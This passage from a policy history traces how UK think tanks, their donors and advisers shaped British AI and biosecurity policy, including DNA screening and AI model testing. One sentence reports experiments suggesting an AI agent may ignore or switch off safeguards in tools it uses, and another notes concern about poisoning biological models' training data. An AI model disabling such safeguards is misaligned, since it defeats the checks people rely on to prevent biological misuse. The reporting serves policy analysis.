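- The institute and UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, should pay for work on built-in safeguards, such as tools that refuse to handle the most dangerous pathogens.
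- The science and technology department should write guidelines for developers, who would follow them voluntarily at first.

They thought nobody understood the risks or the remedies well enough to write good rules, so they did not ask for regulation. They also thought it was not yet practical to test the tools directly, as the institute did with chatbots. Their request was modest given that they believed the risks were "rapidly increasing", and ministers could have agreed to it without annoying the biotechnology industry.

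The regular assessment came closest to happening, although it was CLTR and RAND Europe that published the index in 2025. The recommendation on safeguards has held up less well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Experiments by RAND in July 2026, cited by the Frontier Model Forum, suggest that an AI agent may ignore or switch off the safeguards in a tool it is using. If so, safeguards in the tools can only be one protection among several.

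Rose appeared before the House of Lords committee the following month alongside Piers Millett. Lord Rees, a co-founder of CSER, asked the first question. Baroness Neville-Jones, who had endorsed *Future Proof*, was also on the committee.

Rose told them it was too early for "anything that looks like regulation" of AI in biology, although the risks might justify it later. Meanwhile, she said, the government should hire people who could test models repeatedly and notice when they improved. She added that it is hard for a chatbot to refuse the right questions because, for most of the process, someone planning an attack may ask the same things as a PhD student, and a model that refused all such questions would be useless for research.

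Millett thought the best place to stop an attacker was the point at which a design on a computer becomes physical DNA, because even the cleverest design has to be made by someone. This argument connected AI to synthesis screening, which the advisers had wanted since before ChatGPT, and gave them a new reason to ask for it.

### Synthesis screening after the strategy

The 2023 strategy had promised only discussions about screening. Rose told the committee she thought screening should be compulsory. Companies had told her this would help them, because checking orders costs money and a firm that skips the checks can charge less. A legal duty would also make it easier to ask customers awkward questions about who they are and what they want the DNA for.

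Companies had no shared definition of a dangerous sequence or a legitimate customer, which made screening difficult in practice. The day before the hearing, the White House had published a framework that began with existing official lists of dangerous agents. It planned to extend the framework by October 2026 to sequences that make an organism more harmful. Screening for what a sequence does is much harder than checking it against a list. AI makes screening by function more urgent, since it may help someone design a sequence that works like a dangerous one without closely resembling it.

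Compulsory screening in Britain alone would also have achieved fairly little. Millett understood that only a few British companies made DNA and all of them were already discussing how to screen. A malicious customer could order from abroad. He suggested requiring British scientists to buy DNA only from companies that screen, perhaps as a condition of public funding. He also suggested asking foreign firms for proof of screening before they sold biotechnology products in Britain.

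By October 2024 the government had published voluntary guidance for companies that make DNA and for their customers. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) says that officials published it "on the recommendation of" the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, as the leadership council was now called. The council's original name and design had probably come from the advisers. Rose and Millett had both served on it by the time of the hearing, and Millett told the peers that it had been advising on DNA screening.

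This is the best evidence of influence from the period after the summit. The advisers had proposed the forum and sat on it, and the government publicly credited the forum with a measure they had wanted for years. But industry and other academics also sat on it, and ministers had already promised in the strategy to act on screening. The United States was moving in the same direction. British guidance would probably have appeared in some form without CLTR, perhaps later. Rose and Millett did not get their way on whether it should be compulsory.

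Nearly two years later, ministers had still not decided whether to put the guidance into law. The UK Government said in July 2026 that it had surveyed companies and users to find out how many were following the guidance, and that it planned to decide over the next year. Supporters of compulsory screening had called for it in an open letter a month earlier.

### AI in the strategy's progress reports

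In October 2024, Pat McFadden, the minister then responsible for the Biological Security Strategy, reported to Parliament on its progress. McFadden (2024) listed "new standing capabilities to carry out sensitive testing of biological risks in AI models" among its achievements. The strategy had not called for this testing, which had grown out of the AI taskforce, with its own staff and purpose. Ministers were now counting the testing as biosecurity policy as well.

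This suggests that AI entered biological security policy through the AI taskforce, which had built a way to test whether models could help with weapons. The biosecurity officials then adopted the result. CLTR's biosecurity team was talking to both groups by then and may have helped them understand each other, but it does not seem to have started the process.

The first full progress report, in July 2025, describes the same capability as a way to evaluate how advanced AI "could assist chemical and biological misuse". Officials had also worked with AI companies on the thresholds at which the companies would treat a model as dangerous. The UK Government named AI-enabled scientific tools as a possible new source of misuse in its account of the changing threats to the country. By then, the advisory panel's priorities included the combination of engineering biology with AI and automation.

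AI is far more prominent in the second progress report, of July 2026. In the foreword, Darren Jones, then the responsible minister, promised faster work on "defences against AI-assisted biological threats". Officials wrote that AI, cheaper DNA and laboratory robots were giving more people the skills and knowledge for dangerous research. They also worried that someone might corrupt the training data for biological models or tamper with an automated laboratory. The 2023 strategy had mentioned these "cyberbiosecurity" risks in a single sentence. Britain had also raised the subject with the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons.

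| Measure | Biological Security Strategy, June 2023 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Discussions that "could include" incentives to screen | Voluntary guidance, with a decision on legislation due within a year |
| Government tests of AI models for biological misuse | None | A permanent capability, with a second public report planned |
| Rules on AI-enabled biological tools | None | A plan to "scope options to legislate" |

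The last of these would go further than CLTR had asked in 2024, when its staff thought regulation premature. But officials were still scoping options and promised to legislate only "as soon as parliamentary time allows". The Starmer government, which published the report, left office the same year, so the decision passed to its successor.

Any such law would have to account for the government's own use of these tools. The UK Health Security Agency has AI software that predicts which strains of bird flu might spread to people. Public health officials want these predictions to help them prepare, but they could also interest someone who wants to cause harm. Officials plan to use more AI to look for new pathogens in hospital samples and sewage, so a broad restriction on biological tools could weaken the country's defences.

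Most of the money still goes to disease in general. The government has announced more than £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity laboratories and around £1 billion for protection against pandemics. Both would help after an attack, whether or not the attacker had used AI. The report does not give a separate figure for AI-assisted threats. The closest figure is £15 million for filling all kinds of gaps in biological security, some of it through a competition that invites new uses of AI in diagnosis and treatment.

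By the summer of 2026, AI had become an established part of British biosecurity policy, three years after officials published a strategy that almost ignored it as a threat. The government tested models for dangerous biological knowledge and discussed the results with the companies that built them. But the strategy's progress reports set out no legal duties for makers of AI-enabled biological tools, and no legal requirement for companies selling DNA to check their customers.

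## People and money linking the think tanks, AI companies and government

Some of the people who warned the British government about AI later went to work for it. A few had worked for AI companies or invested in them, and many relied on the same handful of donors. Critics concluded that a clique had taken over AI policy. The connections are well documented, but nearly all involve people who specialised in AI or technology investment, and hardly any link biosecurity to the government's AI team.

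### Jade Leung

Leung has held roles at more of these organisations than anyone else. She helped to found and lead the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) when it was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and later became OpenAI's governance lead, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. When she contributed to *Future Proof* in 2021, she was an adviser at OpenAI and a member of CLTR's board.

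She joined the government's AI team in October 2023. By May 2024 she was its chief technology officer, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, also made her his AI adviser. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that she would split her time between Downing Street and the institute.

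Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she is now vice-chair of the institute, security adviser to the AI Taskforce (a newer body than the 2023 taskforce) and a part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

Her career shows that someone from CLTR's board could reach the centre of government. But she arrived four months after Sunak announced the summit and a month after officials set out its focus, so she cannot have pressed for either decision from inside. She may have spoken to ministers while she was at OpenAI, though there is no public evidence that she did.

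She may have had an earlier influence through her writing. In 2023 she co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, which argued for regulating what it called "'frontier AI' models". That September, the government's taskforce put "Frontier" in its name. The word is fairly distinctive, although AI companies were using it too. Ministers adopted the term but not the paper's main proposal, and Sunak was in no hurry to regulate.

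Leung's field is AI governance, so her rise doesn't show whether biosecurity expertise helped. Her work in Downing Street also covered more than extreme risks. *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, the government's 2025 announcement, linked the job to economic growth. When she stepped down, the AI minister credited her with an AI deal with Ukraine, the government's AI Growth Zones and building up the institute.

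### Matt Clifford and Ian Hogarth

Clifford is the only person close to Sunak with a documented link to the biosecurity advisers. A week after *Future Proof* came out in June 2021, he interviewed Mercer, Dannreuther and Gregory Lewis, the Oxford biosecurity researcher, on his podcast. He wrote in his introduction that after the pandemic, thinking about how to reduce catastrophic risk seemed "both urgent and important". Two years later he helped prepare the summit and warned on television that AI could help people make biological weapons. He continued working for the government under Starmer and was the prime minister's AI adviser until Leung replaced him.

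If biosecurity advice reached Downing Street through a particular person, it was probably Clifford, but the evidence is thin. He may not have adopted the arguments he heard as an interviewer, and he had two years, including the months after ChatGPT's release, to form his opinions. He was also a technology investor with his own contacts. The podcast does show that, well before most people in politics were discussing the dangers of AI, he had heard a biosecurity specialist make the case for preparing for extreme risks.

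Hogarth was an early backer of the AI company Anthropic, whose models his team later tested, and after joining the government he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest, according to The Star. He called the decision "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion.

After the sale, he no longer had a financial reason to favour Anthropic, but selling could not change the opinions that had led him to invest. Someone who backs an AI company early probably already expects the technology to become very powerful. Ministers chose a chair who believed in rapid AI progress, and he had not learnt that view from biologists.

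### Biosecurity specialists and secondments

The biosecurity specialists mostly stayed outside government. Cassidy Nelson, a leading biosecurity adviser, moved from Oxford to CLTR, which gave her no official post. She and Leung, who later became a government AI official, had both served on CLTR's board and contributed to *Future Proof*, so they must have known something of each other's work. It is unknown whether they ever discussed AI and biological weapons.

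Sophie Rose and Piers Millett came closer to government by sitting on the biosecurity leadership council, but it had no authority over AI policy.

A secondment to the AI taskforce would be much better evidence, because the specialist would have worked on the policy inside government. GovAI seconded people to the science and technology department in 2023. According to its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), it also gave British policymakers "extensive advice", wrote them memos and spoke at the summit. The passage on secondments gives no names, but the people sent were presumably AI specialists, since GovAI works on AI governance. They were not Oxford staff, because GovAI had left the university in 2021. Yarin Gal of Oxford and David Krueger of Cambridge, the academics who helped to lead the taskforce's research, both work on machine learning.

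CLTR also arranged placements in government, according to its EA Forum profile, which gives no details of the people, departments or subjects. No biosecurity researcher from Oxford or Cambridge is named in the public record as a secondee to the Cabinet Office or the taskforce, but there may have been one, because departments do not routinely announce secondments.

CLTR's access to government may have owed more to its founders' earlier jobs than to anyone's scientific field. Mercer had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, where he also advised the secretary of state's office and wrote speeches. Before that he was a senior manager at a London public affairs consultancy (CSER's *Angus Mercer*). He would have known how to get a paper to a minister, whether it was about viruses or AI.

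### Who paid for CLTR

Most of CLTR's known funding before Bletchley came from Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype and co-founded CSER. He gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where five or six recommenders estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant. The donor decides how far to trust each recommender, and a computer simulation turns these judgements into grant amounts, which the donor can adjust.

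The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,013,000 from Tallinn for Alpenglow, as CLTR was then called. *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists a further $885,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) recommended another $908,000, bringing the total to $2,806,000. The fund favours projects that excite at least one recommender, so grants of this size do not show that all the recommenders rated CLTR highly.

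The rest of the known money came from other funders. The EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021) records $100,000 for improving Britain's resilience to "existential and global catastrophic risks". CLTR's 2022 annual report, as summarised in the EA Forum profile, mentions $100,000 from the Powoki Foundation and over £1 million from an unnamed private foundation.

Two more donors to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience appear in the record only after the summit. In December 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind that spring's letter calling for a pause in AI development, published a recommended grant in *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* (2023). It gave no award date, so it may have decided on the grant before Bletchley. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, made a grant in August 2024 under both its AI and biosecurity programmes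 (Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*).

| Period | Funder | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Bletchley | EA Infrastructure Fund | April 2021 | $100,000 |
| Before Bletchley | Jaan Tallinn | First half of 2021 | $1,013,000 |
| Before Bletchley | Jaan Tallinn | Second half of 2021 | $885,000 |
| Before Bletchley | Jaan Tallinn | First half of 2022 | $908,000 |
| Before Bletchley | Unnamed private foundation | In the 2022 annual report | Over £1 million |
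| Before Bletchley | Powoki Foundation | In the 2022 annual report | $100,000 |
| Published after Bletchley | Future of Life Institute | December 2023 | $769,000 |
| After Bletchley | Open Philanthropy | August 2024 | £4 million over three years, plus up to £3 million to match other donations |

Tallinn therefore supplied roughly two-thirds of the known money from before the summit. The list may have gaps. The EA Infrastructure Fund, for example, says it can make anonymous grants and refer applicants to private donors who don't have to report anything publicly. There is no evidence that CLTR used either route.

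Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy all gave CLTR "general support", which it could spend as it liked. That makes it less likely that a donor dictated particular advice, though donors have little need to do so if they can choose an organisation whose opinions they already share.

### CLTR and effective altruism

Much of this money came from people involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. Many of its members prioritise preventing human extinction. Tallinn's grants to CLTR went through a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, presumably because Alpenglow was a limited company.

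The Centre for Long-Term Resilience says, more cautiously, that it draws on "some of the ideas of effective altruism", mainly the focus on problems that are important, neglected and tractable. It lists these ideas last among its influences, alongside social justice and after academic research on catastrophic risk, corporate risk management and several areas of public policy. It also calls itself independent and non-partisan.

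The intellectual debt is clear in *Future Proof*, which rated each policy area by how badly the government neglected it. The statement seems a fair account of where CLTR's ideas came from, but it gives less idea of how much CLTR depended on the movement's donors. When CLTR published this wording, it also had a reason to keep some distance, because Sam Bankman-Fried, once one of effective altruism's richest supporters, had been convicted of fraud.

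### Other groups with the same donors

Tallinn gave grants to much of the small field in which the advisers worked. In the first half of 2021 he also supported Krueger's research group at Cambridge ($1 million), a collaboration with the Future of Humanity Institute ($478,000), CSER ($145,000) and the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers ($171,000). GovAI received $591,000 later that year. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in California, received $1,274,000 in the same funding round as CLTR.

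Krueger and Redwood both later worked with the taskforce. By 2023, one man had helped fund a think tank that advised ministers, research centres that submitted evidence, a group inside Parliament, and two of the people or organisations the government turned to for AI research. There is no evidence that he arranged this. A wealthy donor who had worried about AI for years would naturally have supported many of the people the government sought out once it became worried too.

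A grant from Tallinn does not prove that the recipient agreed with him. His interests were broad, and the 2022 list also includes $20,000 for the Cave Exploration Society.

### The charge that a network captured policy

Orlowski (2023) made the most hostile version of the criticism in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*, an article in the online magazine Spiked. He wrote that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and blamed "tech-bro advisers" and the money of rich effective altruists, naming Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. An unnamed Whitehall insider had told him that questioning the new orthodoxy would end a person's career.

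Orlowski's own chronology weakens the theory that advisers with rich donors captured Westminster. He points out that the National AI Strategy of September 2021 gave existential risk three paragraphs on the last of its 62 pages. By then the Future of Humanity Institute was 16 years old, *Future Proof* had been published and Tallinn's money had begun to reach CLTR. The advisers and donors were already active when the strategy gave the risk so little space, so something else has to explain why policy changed in 2023.

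He also blames the wrong donors in CLTR's case. Its known grants from before Bletchley include none from Bankman-Fried or from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder is Moskovitz. GovAI fits his account better, because it had staff inside the department that ran the summit and Open Philanthropy was its largest funder.

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, argued that fears of extinction had often "eclipsed" the harm that AI companies were already doing, and had drawn governments closer to those companies. Most safety measures were voluntary, and the industry helped to design them. The institute recalled a speech given in London during the summit by Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, who said there were other threats that "to many people, also feel existential", such as faulty and discriminatory systems.

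Much of this describes Britain well. At Bletchley the companies agreed to testing voluntarily, and the government had no plan to require it by law. Ministers preferred a voluntary approach because they wanted to attract AI businesses. The think tanks were not the main reason. Whittlestone had said before the summit that promises from companies were not enough, and Leung and her co-authors had argued for regulation.

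AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) is milder still. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decisions, takes long-term risk seriously. It objects that effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in today's choices, receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. This could be true even if nobody had captured policymaking. A minister who hears from five well-funded groups about extinction and one poorly funded group about welfare algorithms may get a lopsided view of the problem, even if all the advisers are honest.

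The same dispute has since intensified in the United States. In November 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Open Philanthropy of paying for "propaganda". He cited polling in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms (Fortune, 2025). The two countries differ in so many other ways that the poll is almost no evidence of one grant-maker's effect. Sacks also had ties to the venture capital industry and opposed AI regulation, so his own motives are open to the same suspicion.

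### How scarce the experts were

Defenders of the advisers can argue that the government had few other people to ask in 2023. It had one AI researcher in the technology department that June and more than 30 within a year, but they were hard to recruit. The institute's staff can earn up to £145,000 below the most senior posts, and many have turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies.

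Pay on that scale probably narrowed the range of opinion among the researchers testing AI for the government, without anyone intending it. Researchers who fear that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe have a much stronger reason to give up that pay for government work than those who think it is harmless.

The shortage of experts was real, but donors had also helped to shape which experts were available. GovAI took 12 people on its three-month fellowships in 2022 and 24 in 2023, and planned for 37 in 2024. Former fellows have gone to the AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but also to the AI Now Institute, so the training did not produce only one kind of opinion. Still, an official looking for someone trained in frontier AI governance would have found many people whose training Open Philanthropy or Tallinn had helped to fund. Experts were scarce only if the government had already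 decided that the subject was frontier AI, because British specialists in discrimination law or data protection were easy to find.

### How open the advice was

*Future Proof*, CLTR's submissions and GovAI's blog post on what the summit should try to achieve were all public, and many people said they were wrong. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, written for the Institute for Government the week before Bletchley, Gill noted complaints about the summit's "narrow cast list" and gloomy focus, though he thought Sunak deserved credit for trying. The government also invited some of its critics to the summit, including the AI Now Institute, and sent a draft of its discussion paper to Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic.

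This defence is weaker for unrecorded conversations and for policy that a secondee drafted inside a department, because critics could not answer advice they had never seen. The problem would be worse if officials with doubts also kept quiet, as Orlowski's insider suggests, but that claim comes from one anonymous remark in a polemical article.

### Whether shared funding matters

Tracing a warning to Tallinn's funding gives critics a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is false. Researchers still have to test the claim itself, for example by measuring in a laboratory whether a chatbot helps a beginner grow cells.

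Shared funding matters more when officials cannot test a claim and have to rely on experts' agreement. Suppose four advisers each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and the other evidence is evenly balanced. If they form their opinions separately and all say yes, the odds that they are right are about 30 to 1. If three of them copied the fourth, the odds are only 7 to 3, so an official who treated the four opinions as independent would be far too confident.

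CLTR, GovAI and the Oxford and Cambridge centres shared authors, board members and a major donor, but they differed in what they emphasised. Millett stressed DNA screening, Ord wanted to reorganise the civil service, and Whittlestone was almost worried that the extreme risks she had spent years writing about were getting too much attention.
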